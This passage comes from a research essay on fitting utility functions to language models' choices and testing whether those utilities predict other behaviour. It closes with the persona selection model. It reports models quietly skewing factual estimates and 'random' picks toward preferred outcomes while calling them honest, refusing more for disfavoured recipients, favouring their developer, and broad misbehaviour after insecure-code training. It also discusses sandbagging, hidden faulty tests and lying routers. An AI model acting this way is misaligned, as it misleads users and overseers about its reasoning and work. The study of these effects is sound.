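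The first term is the money the player keeps, α penalises keeping more than half, and β penalises giving away more than half. When the player offers less than half, giving away another 1% of the pot costs 0.01 and reduces the penalty by 0.02α. The best offer is therefore half the pot if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

Most models offered close to half of the pot, whatever its size. The estimate of α was about 1.5 for Microsoft's Phi 4 and 3.7 for OLMo 2, while Cook and colleagues cite human estimates between 0.4 and 0.5 for the two penalties. Llama 4 Maverick, with an estimated α of 0.17, mostly made low offers, and Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing.

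But the fairness depended on how the game was described. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1% when it advised the player, but gave about 44% when it was the player. The researchers also rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, and offers moved towards zero. A utility function over the two players' money can't fit both versions. One that also depends on who the players are could fit them, but we would need new data to predict what the model does in a third setting.

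Buchanan and Foster studied risk by asking twelve models to choose between investments. They defined utility as μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation of returns and β measures risk aversion. In one example, option A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. With returns written as decimals, B has the higher utility if β is below 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67. Every model was risk averse, but to differing degrees, so the same client would get a different portfolio from different companies' models. The researchers could also fine-tune a model to a chosen level of risk aversion with high precision.

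Patience was harder to measure. Cook and colleagues told models that they were unemployed and received a job offer each day, which they could accept permanently or refuse in the hope of a better one. Larger models usually had a clear lowest wage they would accept, which can be used to calculate a discount factor. The averages were between 0.2 and 0.8 per day. At 0.5, income a week away is worth less than 1% of the same income today, which is unreasonably impatient for someone choosing a permanent job. For a given model and prompt, the estimates also typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3 across sets of wages and benefits. In some trials, no discount factor could explain the choices. A model that chooses coherently in a simple game therefore may not do so in a task with several steps.

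### Order, labels and wording

Some of what looks like preference is a habit of picking a certain position or label. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked 59 model versions to choose among labels when no option was better than another. The choices were significantly uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests. When the labels ZK, MP, RV and QT appeared in changing orders, a version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, and Grok 3 picked whichever label came first in all 50 of its.

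Such habits also affect preference experiments. In Wang and colleagues' occupational tasks, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first of two equally attractive options were 257 to 1. Weaker models' strong position biases may explain some of the apparent rise in coherence with capability. When the researchers excluded these models, the correlation between capability and preference cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 for questions, and was −0.25 for occupational tasks, which is not distinguishable from chance. They prefer the unfiltered figures, arguing that intransitive choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Those figures are reasonable for measuring how exploitable a model is, but not for finding out whether larger models have more orderly values.

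The standard remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, which means asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects express indifference when the prompt doesn't offer it as an answer. Between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was listed as option A. It consistently picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging turns the $3,000 choice into a 50–50 preference, and it made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices.

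A constant push towards the first option would produce the same pattern. Suppose the push equals an advantage of 3 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The model then picks the first of two equal options 95% of the time, but it picks an option that is better by 6 at least 95% of the time in either position. The two explanations differ for weak preferences. If one option is better by 1, the model picks it 98% of the time when it is listed first and 12% when it is listed second. The average is 55%, compared with 73% without the push. Averaging therefore understates weak preferences, while a separate position term, like the one Wang and colleagues used, can recover them. Neither method predicts the model's choice in a single conversation unless the push is added back in.

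GPT-4o's answers about the car also don't show whether it was indifferent or had a preferential gap, because the changes from $3,000 to $10,000 or $1,000 are too large to distinguish between the two.

Irrelevant options can also change models' answers. Buchanan and Foster found that their models almost never chose intransitively or preferred an investment with a lower return and more risk. But adding a third investment that was worse than both others changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two, though the order of preference stayed fairly stable. The change in strength is a greater problem for exchange rates, which depend on strength of preference, than for rankings.

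Numbers that models state directly have a similar problem. If someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, they should accept the second plus $20 in place of the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to give such figures on behalf of a described person and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own choices are equally inconsistent.

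A utility function can be fitted to a model's choices even when it explains little of them. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms and calculated how much the models would pay for each feature. The results made economic sense for three larger models. Four smaller ones showed problems such as always choosing the first room or appearing to prefer higher prices, and the fitted functions explained little of their behaviour. For the larger models, the estimated amounts fell when the prompt described the user as a student on a budget and rose when it described a business traveller. A travel assistant should adapt in this way, but this means the estimates describe a model together with its prompt.

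### When "no preference" is an option

Forced choice can also create a ranking where the model would otherwise give none. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the 11 countries from the exchange-rate study. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, some countries scored higher than others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the question.

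Their experiment averages ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so it is not an exact replication. It also does not show that the forced choices are meaningless. A model may have learned that "no preference" is the proper answer to a question about the value of lives, yet still favour one country when it has to allocate something scarce. The neutral answers are a better guide to what GPT-4o will tell a user who asks about the value of lives, and the forced ones may be a better guide to how an automated system will behave when it must pick one of two options. Only a test of an agent's actual allocations can show which answers predict them.

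Khan and colleagues also reversed the answer scales in opinion surveys, or asked for a number instead of the full answer. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. When models compared cover letters, their ratings for several cultural traits changed if they were asked to give reasons first.

### What a good fit over a fixed menu establishes

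Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, new phrasings and different labels, and in the middle of long software tasks. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, which rules out crude explanations of the result. For example, a program that always picked the option with more letters would have perfectly transitive preferences, but its ranking would change when the options were translated.

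Utilities can correlate highly even when many individual answers change. In Satla and Nagaraj's tests on questions with correct answers, GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after they changed the labels, but 11 of its answers were different. Only 4 answers changed when they repeated the original prompt exactly.

The other check is held-out accuracy, the share of choices that the utilities predict correctly among pairs left out of the fitting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an average of 94.4% for seven newer models, and never less than 88.9%, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities would reach the same average for a model that sorted a large menu into nine equal tiers, always preferred a higher tier, and chose at random within a tier. About one pair in nine would fall within a tier, and the utilities would predict half of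 those correctly, so the accuracy would be 1 − 1/18, or 94.4%. Such a score therefore requires a real ranking, but the ranking can be fairly coarse.

The held-out pairs also consist of outcomes that appear in other pairs. The fitted model assigns utilities only to those 500 outcomes, so it can't predict choices involving a new one. That would require a rule that links utility to features of the outcome, such as the number of lives involved or how tedious a task is. A stricter test would hold out whole outcomes and question formats, and check whether the rule predicts the choices involving them.

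A good fit also has more than one possible explanation. A model that ranks states of the world by how good they are would fit a utility function, but so would one that predicts which answer most people would give, or which answer suits a helpful assistant. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. That would be compatible with all three explanations. In each case, the fitted function is an as-if objective for answering questions of this kind. An evaluator can use it to predict many more answers to such questions, but would need separate experiments to find out whether it also predicts how hard a model works, what it advises or what it does as an agent.

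## Do fitted utilities predict what models do in other tasks?

If we say that someone wants to protect pandas, we expect her to give to panda charities, recommend them to friends, and perhaps work harder on a project that would help pandas, as well as choose pandas on a survey. Attributing a goal to an agent is useful because the goal, combined with the agent's beliefs, predicts many kinds of behaviour. A utility function fitted to forced choices must also predict behaviour in other tasks, without being refitted.

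Several groups tested this in 2026. The fitted preferences predicted what models recommend and how they answer questions that leave room for judgement, but predicted very little about how well models perform tasks.

### Does a preferred outcome improve a model's work?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman fitted utilities to seven models' choices with the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The researchers then had the models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking by fitted utility and once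 for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models then compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

The same setup let the researchers test other ways of influencing the writing. Win rates leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes.

| Text in question | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
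| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Written after an exhortation to make the greatest possible effort | Written without the exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Written by a model told it is "world-class" | Written by a model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Written for a harmful cause, such as research on biological weapons | Written with no sponsor | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

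Offering models outcomes they preferred made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Neither a larger gap in utility between the two prizes nor letting the models reason before writing reliably helped. Exhortation helped in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could tell when they did. The result for harmful causes, which excludes outright refusals, shows that the models did not simply ignore the sponsor.

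### Lack of motivation, or the usual standard?

A model that is already doing its best can't respond to an incentive. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same work, reports that exhortation did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and code, so those tests can't measure motivation. The writing tasks can, because exhortation did improve the texts. But offering preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with the prompt that exhortation had easily beaten. That prompt promised money for a children's hospital, which the models may also value, so a competition with no prize is a fairer baseline. The win rate against that baseline did not rise with the utility of the prize either.

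The fitted utilities don't account for the essay results, even allowing for the fact that most of the low-ranked outcomes were still good. Saving one person is worse than saving a thousand but better than saving nobody. An agent that cared about both outcomes and didn't mind effort would write its best essay for either, so the two essays should be equally good and exhortation should not improve them. If the agent did mind effort, it should try harder to save the thousand. The models wrote better essays when exhorted, but not when the outcome at stake was better.

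The defence works better for outcomes that a model ranks below doing nothing, because the model would then have a reason to lose. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps in utility, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that this advantage came entirely from the political policies, apparently because models wrote worse for policies they disliked. They did not write better for preferred policies than for an unspecified prize.

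A more plausible explanation for the null result is that a model infers from the request what standard of writing is wanted and writes to it. Exhortation changes the request, but offering a prize does not. After exhortation, incident reports were about 66 words longer and essays about 17 words longer, with more rare words, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. The 76.8% may therefore partly reflect compliance with a request for more elaborate writing, rather than effort the models had been holding back. Similarly, a professional translator who prefers pandas to cockroaches might work equally carefully for both charities. On this reading, models may still have preferences about outcomes, but no single utility function over outcomes governs everything they do.

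The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed, as a commenter on the post suggested. The reply was that harmful causes did change the writing when they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The second point is stronger evidence, because a model trained to avoid harm might react to a mention of biological weapons whether or not it believed in the sponsor. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models available.

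### Advice, refusals and right answers

Preferences predict a model's answers much better when a user asks it what to choose. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five unnamed models from two developers ranked 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should give to. The ranking implied by this advice was almost the same as the original, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When they asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

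Predicting donation recommendations from fitted utilities is a fairly easy test, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" require nearly the same comparison. A model that judged only which recipient does more good would give the same answer to both questions. The models were also told that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences.

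The pattern in refusals is less expected. Slama and colleagues found that all five models took more attempts to give an answer about recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). A user who asks about such a recipient is therefore more likely to get no advice, and cannot tell that the model's ranking contributed. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing, calling the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals about their favourite quarter of recipients but in only 51% to 61% of refusals about their least favourite quarter.

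The effect almost disappeared when the task had a right answer. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no reliable difference. For one model, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but the effect was consistent rather than large: accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that involved web search or computer security, although they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

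Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training for helpfulness may override a model's preferences when the model is helping a user with a task, or the preferences may be learned associations that produce consistent rankings but have little influence on anything else. If helpfulness training suppresses the preferences, they should affect performance more in models that have had less of it, so testing such models could help to decide between the explanations.

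The gap between reported and acted-on preferences also depends on which answers a model may give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. When the abstract questions included a neutral option, models could choose it for weak or undecided comparisons, and their remaining preferences matched their forced choices in the scenarios much better. But when the scenarios also included a neutral option, many models chose it so consistently that the correlation fell to about zero or below. Evaluators can therefore predict forced decisions better by letting the model decline to rank options in the abstract questions and using only the comparisons where it expresses a preference.

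### How preferences shift answers that are hard to check

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, studied questions that have several defensible answers. In one experiment, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Half of the prompts with a bet reverse the two causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate when there is no bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would send the donation to the good cause about half the time. The estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sent it there about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

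In one run, the good cause required an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 48, 41 and finally 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

This effect is far larger than the one in the writing competition, although both prompts attach an outcome to what the model writes. One likely reason is that the model's answer determines the result of the bet, so the model can secure the better outcome by assuming fewer spots per giraffe. In the competition, it can only improve its odds against unknown rivals.

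The giraffe experiment does not test a fitted utility, however, because Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from the same answers those values are supposed to explain. It is also unclear which values these are, because the bias was at or near its strongest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked.

Their experiment on leisure activities tests whether a model's ratings predict its choices in a different task. Models rated 100 activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a user asked them to pick one of two activities completely at random for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model had access to a clock and to 0.14 when it had access to a coin flip. With the clock, the model often decided what the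 digits would mean only after it had read them. A coin leaves less room for this, since heads normally stands for the first option. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

The models might have been trying to steer the friends towards a better weekend. To check, the researchers also had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user. The models' own preferences usually predicted the picks better than these ratings did, but the two were too similar to rule out that the models were trying to help.

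Claude models also showed a small bias towards Anthropic, the company that makes them. In one experiment, a user was deciding whether to take a better-paid but less interesting job, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A user can't detect this from a single answer, only by comparing many answers to prompts that differ in the companies' names.

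In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If the result replicates, preferences can affect models' persistence as well as what they answer, at least when the preferred person benefits directly from the task.

### Separating beliefs from costs

A decision depends on what an agent believes as well as on what it prefers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured beliefs and preferences separately in medical diagnosis. They gave four models descriptions of patients who might have a condition such as diabetes or heart disease. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability *p* that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The expected costs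 of these options are

- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed case
- defer: a fixed cost

The researchers assumed that a model usually picks the option with the lowest expected penalty, with some random variation, and searched for the penalties that best explained its decisions. Only the ratios between the penalties matter. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferral, the model should rule out the condition when its probability, *p*, is below 0.125, diagnose it when *p* is above 0.5, and defer in between.

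The fitted costs matched from 61% of decisions (Llama 4 Scout) to 82% (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning). The costs that models reported when asked directly matched only 24% to 60% of decisions, and they exaggerated how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The exception was Llama's self-reports about specific patients, which matched its decisions almost as well as the fitted costs did.

These figures measure fit, not prediction, because the costs are fitted to the same decisions they explain. Some fits are also easy to achieve. If a model almost always defers, a very low cost of deferral reproduces its behaviour but reveals little about how it weighs the two kinds of error.

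Yamin and colleagues then tried to forecast the effect of a prompt that told a model which costs to use. They calculated how much its decisions should improve, judged by those costs, if the model adopted them and its beliefs stayed the same. The correlation between forecast and actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they used costs refitted to the model's decisions after the prompt. The higher figure can be calculated only after seeing those decisions, so it isn't a forecast, but it indicates that the models behaved as if their costs had changed, though often not to the costs in the prompt. For GPT-5, the cost ratios moved away from the requested values in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

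### Why probabilities changed the implied costs

If beliefs and costs were separate parts of a model's decision-making, giving it the correct probability should change only its beliefs. Forecasts of improvement based on this assumption failed, with a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. The correlation was 0.75 when the forecasts also used the costs implied by the models' new decisions. The models deferred less often when the prompt included a probability, as if they had assigned a higher cost to deferring.

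Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 70% chance of being ill, and it defers. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of 0.3, so deferring must have a loss below 0.3. Then someone adds the 70% figure to the prompt and the model diagnoses the illness, which implies that deferring has a loss above 0.3. The probability is the same in both cases, so, random variation aside, no fixed set of losses explains both decisions.

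Yamin and colleagues also tested this case by giving the models their own earlier estimates. The estimates added no outside information, but supplying them substantially changed the implied costs and raised the match between decisions and fitted costs to 85–100%. Errors in the estimates probably don't explain the change, because adding random noise that shifted the estimates by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%.

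A likely explanation is that the models don't normally compare a probability with a threshold. They may follow a cautious habit, such as leaving the decision to a doctor, and switch to a threshold rule when the prompt contains a number they can apply it to. The fitted cost of deferral would then reflect how the model reaches a decision as well as what it prefers. So a hospital that fitted costs to a model's decisions from written notes shouldn't rely on those costs after adding a risk score to the notes.

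### From questionnaires to games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fitted preferences and decision habits together. They used three games between a language model and a partner that followed a fixed rule. The players could pay into a fund that benefited both, pay to reduce the risk of a shared loss, or draw on a resource that could run out. Their choices also had an environmental effect. The utility function was

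U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

where X is the model's own money, Y the partner's money and E the environmental result. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* measure how much the model cares about money, inequality and the environment, and *a* is the share of its concern about money that goes to the partner. Further parameters allowed for short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the previous move, and random lapses.

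The researchers also fitted this function to 15 choice tests, most of them established questionnaires from economics and psychology. In these tests, three models with no special instructions chose as if they valued their partner's money about as much as their own (*a* of about 0.5), but in all three games *a* was close to zero.

The difference matters for prediction. Suppose each token that a player pays into the fund returns 0.4 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner. Paying in a token then costs the player 0.6, so a player who cares only about how much money each of them gets should pay if 0.8*a* is greater than 0.6(1 − *a*), or when *a* is above about 0.43. The estimate of *a* from the questionnaires therefore predicts that the model will pay in everything, while the estimate from the games predicts that it will pay in nothing.

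Abels and colleagues compared the questionnaire-based predictions with what the models did in the final round of each game, where poor planning can't explain a difference because no later rounds remain. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. Their effects on the partner and the environment varied more.

Parameters fitted in one game were better at predicting actions in another. The researchers instructed the models to hold certain priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and fitted parameters separately for each combination of model, instructions and game. Without refitting, the parameters from one game usually predicted the model's next action in another at least as accurately as a near-perfect planner given the instructed priorities. Parameters from the shared-loss game gave the best predictions for the other two. Results were weaker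 in some other directions, especially from the shared-resource game to the shared-fund game.

The design contributed to this success. Each model received the same priorities in every game, so the instructions could have produced much of the consistency. The researchers also transferred the decision habits along with the preferences, which gives their method an advantage over a rival method that assumes near-perfect planning. Even with the same instructions, the weights varied between games. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the shared-loss game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The experiment therefore supports using behaviour in one game to predict behaviour in a similar one, but it does not establish that uninstructed models have fixed preferences.

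### When can an evaluator rely on a fitted utility?

Fitted utilities predicted behavior most clearly when the preference bore directly on which answer to give, such as which recipient to recommend or which activity to pick. An outside rule can remove this influence, as the coin flip mostly did. Freedom in how to respond is not enough for a preference to matter, since an essay can take many forms and the prizes still left its quality unchanged. When a task has its own standard, as a translation or a factual question does, models mostly seem to follow that standard regardless of who benefits.

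For fitted utilities to predict choices in another task, the model also has to reach its decisions in the same way. A new kind of decision may be a bigger problem than a new subject. Questionnaires and games can both concern the division of money, but the games add a partner's strategy and several competing aims. In the medical experiments, adding a single number made the previously fitted costs misleading.

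For example, an evaluator of a purchasing agent should fit a utility function to the agent's choices in realistic purchases where price, quality and delivery time conflict. The fitted utility should also predict the agent's choices better than simple rules such as "buy the cheapest" or "ask a human", since a rule like "ask a human" would have matched many of the medical decisions.

Safety testers need to know whether models sandbag (deliberately underperform). Betley and colleagues found no sign that values lead current models to do this in tests of dangerous capabilities. But the essays for harmful causes show that a model can do worse work without refusing. A model's ranking of animals or countries is a poor guide to whether it will underperform on a weapons-related test, so an evaluator would need to vary the test's stated purpose and compare the scores.

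## Do the goals belong to the model or to the character it plays?

Some of the preferences described so far changed when researchers changed the prompt. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, gave away far more money as a player in the dictator game than it recommended giving as an adviser. One possible explanation is that the prompt determines which persona (a character with its own traits and aims) the model produces, and that the preferences belong to the persona. If so, an evaluator needs to find out which personas a model can produce and which prompts produce each one.

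### Predictors that produce characters

This idea comes from thinking about models that have had only pretraining, which learn from text by millions of people who want different things. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting this text well requires inferring what the likely author believes, wants and intends, and that these inferences then shape what the model writes next. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus called such a model a simulator. On this view, the model has no goal of its own but produces characters that do. The laws of physics similarly govern both a climber trying to reach a summit and a stone rolling down from it, without favouring either.

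Andreas illustrates the argument with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and had it write new ones. About a third of the new articles fitted each type of author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal activity at the fifth word 98% of the time. When he started the network in the average internal state for the first type, 89% of what it wrote fitted that type.

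The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, since one article contradicts the next, but it can write like an author whose beliefs are consistent. Human writing is very different from an encyclopedia of random facts, because people write in pursuit of aims. Andreas also cites a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable. Setting that unit by hand controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

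### The policy as a mixture

We can write the simulator view as a formula. If *k* stands for a persona and πₖ for that persona's policy, then

π(y | x) = Σ P(k | x) πₖ(y | x), summed over all personas k

where P(k | x) is the probability of persona *k* given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the persona's prior probability times the probability that this persona would have produced the text, or appeared in it.

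Suppose a coding model can produce two personas, a careful engineer with a prior probability of 0.8 and a corner-cutter with 0.2. When a test is faulty, the careful engineer reports it 90% of the time and the corner-cutter 10%. The prompt includes sloppy code that is four times as likely to appear with the corner-cutter as with the careful engineer. The weights become 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4, which are equal, so each persona has a probability of 0.5.

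| Text so far | Careful engineer | Corner-cutter | Chance of reporting the faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 0.8 | 0.2 | 74% |
| One piece of sloppy code | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Two pieces of sloppy code | 0.2 | 0.8 | 26% |

An evaluator who fitted an objective to the behaviour in each row would get three different objectives, although the model's weights are the same in all three.

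The model's own output also becomes evidence about which character it is playing. If it hides the faulty test in the second row, the probability of the corner-cutter rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance that the model reports the next faulty test falls to 18%. If it reports the test, that chance rises to 82%. A model that mixes characters should therefore be fairly consistent within a run but differ between runs. A model that effectively flipped a coin at each faulty test would have the same average reporting rate without this pattern, so an evaluator can tell the two apart by looking at whole runs.

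The formula is informative only if a few personas, described in advance, account for behaviour in many contexts. If we can invent personas freely, the formula fits any policy, because we can always posit a single persona that behaves exactly like the model.

### Pursuing a goal by conditioning

A predictor can even pursue a goal without storing a utility function. A commenter on *On Goal-Models*, a forum post about alternatives to utility functions, gives the example of decision transformers. These networks learn to predict recorded behaviour, such as people playing Atari games. To make one play well, we tell it that the player goes on to win and sample the moves it then predicts. The probability of a move is

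P(move | win) = P(move) × P(win | move) / P(win)

Suppose the recorded players made a safe move in 90% of games and won half of those, and made a bold move in the other 10% and won 80% of those. Conditioning on a win raises the probability of the bold move from 10% to 0.08/(0.45 + 0.08), or 15%, but an agent that maximised its chance of winning would make the bold move every time.

This is the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with recorded play as the reference model, the logarithm of the chance of winning as the reward, and β = 1. The policy therefore behaves as if it were optimizing an objective, although the network need not contain one.

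The commenter lists two further weaknesses of this method. It treats correlation as cause. If poker players raise when they hold strong cards, and the records leave out the cards, a network conditioned on winning will raise even with weak ones. The method also assumes that the player will choose later moves as the recorded players did, so it may avoid an opening that only an expert could exploit.

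### The persona selection model

A modern assistant has had much more than pretraining, so the simulator view might no longer apply to it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that it largely does. Their account, from Anthropic, makes four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
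2. Post-training updates this distribution. Each training example is evidence about one character, the Assistant, whose replies the model predicts.
3. The result is still a distribution, so context and chance affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the system behaves. To predict its behaviour, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

The best evidence comes from cases where training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Models trained to put security holes into code unasked also start to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code. The equations of training can't explain the difference, because they give the best policy for each prompt separately. Marks and colleagues explain it by what each example implies about the Assistant, since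 someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions. Similarly, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds went on to claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century.

Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. In a version of GPT-4o with this broad misbehaviour, one internal feature controlled much of it, and the same feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Some odd behaviour also seems to come from stories. When researchers wrote the start of a thought about a secret goal and had Claude Opus 4 finish it, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that goal.

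Most of these explanations came after the results, however, and the account predicts the direction of a change in behaviour better than its size. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 94.9% to a programmer being careful, 5% to careless and 0.1% to malicious, and that these types leave a security hole in a given program 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. One insecure program raises the probability of the malicious type to only 3.5%, and the careless type becomes the most likely, at 59%. Ten such programs, treated as independent evidence, raise the probability of the malicious type above 99.9%. To forecast how far misbehaviour will spread, we would need to measure these probabilities before training.

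Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that seems unlike any character's, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They suggest that the model is portraying the Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well, as an author who gets a fact wrong passes the mistake on to a character. This is plausible for arithmetic, but if we explained every strange behaviour as a poor portrayal, no observation would count against the account.

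### Is there an agent behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether any agency exists outside the Assistant. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about the preferred ones. They describe several possibilities:

| View | Source of goal-directed behaviour | Is understanding the Assistant enough to predict the system? |
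|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The characters; the network runs them neutrally | Yes |
| Actor | A second, human-like character who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor never distorts the part |
| Narrative | The story in which the Assistant appears, such as one about corruption | No |
| Router | Partly a simple mechanism that selects the character | Not always |
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | No |

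The router is the least familiar of these. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to produce a character who knows the results and lies. It could also learn to route only these questions to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character tells the truth as far as it knows, so a test for dishonest characters would find no dishonesty, even though the system as a whole misleads its users.

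The main argument for agency outside the Assistant comes from reinforcement learning. Networks that started with random weights have become superhuman at chess and Go without seeing any human games, so training can create goal-directed behaviour even when there is no character for it to come from. The more reinforcement learning developers use, the more opportunity there is for this to happen in language models. One possible form is reward-seeking, in which a model chooses what it believes its grader rewards.

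A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues provides some support. They wrote a user message in which a coin would decide between two tasks. Heads meant calculating a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It also favoured the more attractive task across 50 variants, including ones that swapped heads and tails. The pretrained model behind it gave each result a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences thus affected what the model wrote in the user's message.

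The main argument against a second agent is that training would not need to build one. A pretrained model can already produce characters who pursue all kinds of goals, and developers mostly reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show, so adapting an existing character is an easier way to earn the reward than developing new goal-directed machinery. Signs of a standing goal are also rare outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file. A simpler explanation for the coin flips is that training made the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes.

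I think the argument against is more convincing for ordinary conversation, where training rewards human-like behaviour, than for models that practise for long periods on tasks where only the result counts. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account predicted behaviour no worse after post-training grew substantially in 2025, but they did not measure this.

### One scale, opposite preferences

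If personas have different preferences, a model might store each set separately or use a shared mechanism for all of them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a shared mechanism in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000 and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity at the end of the prompt.

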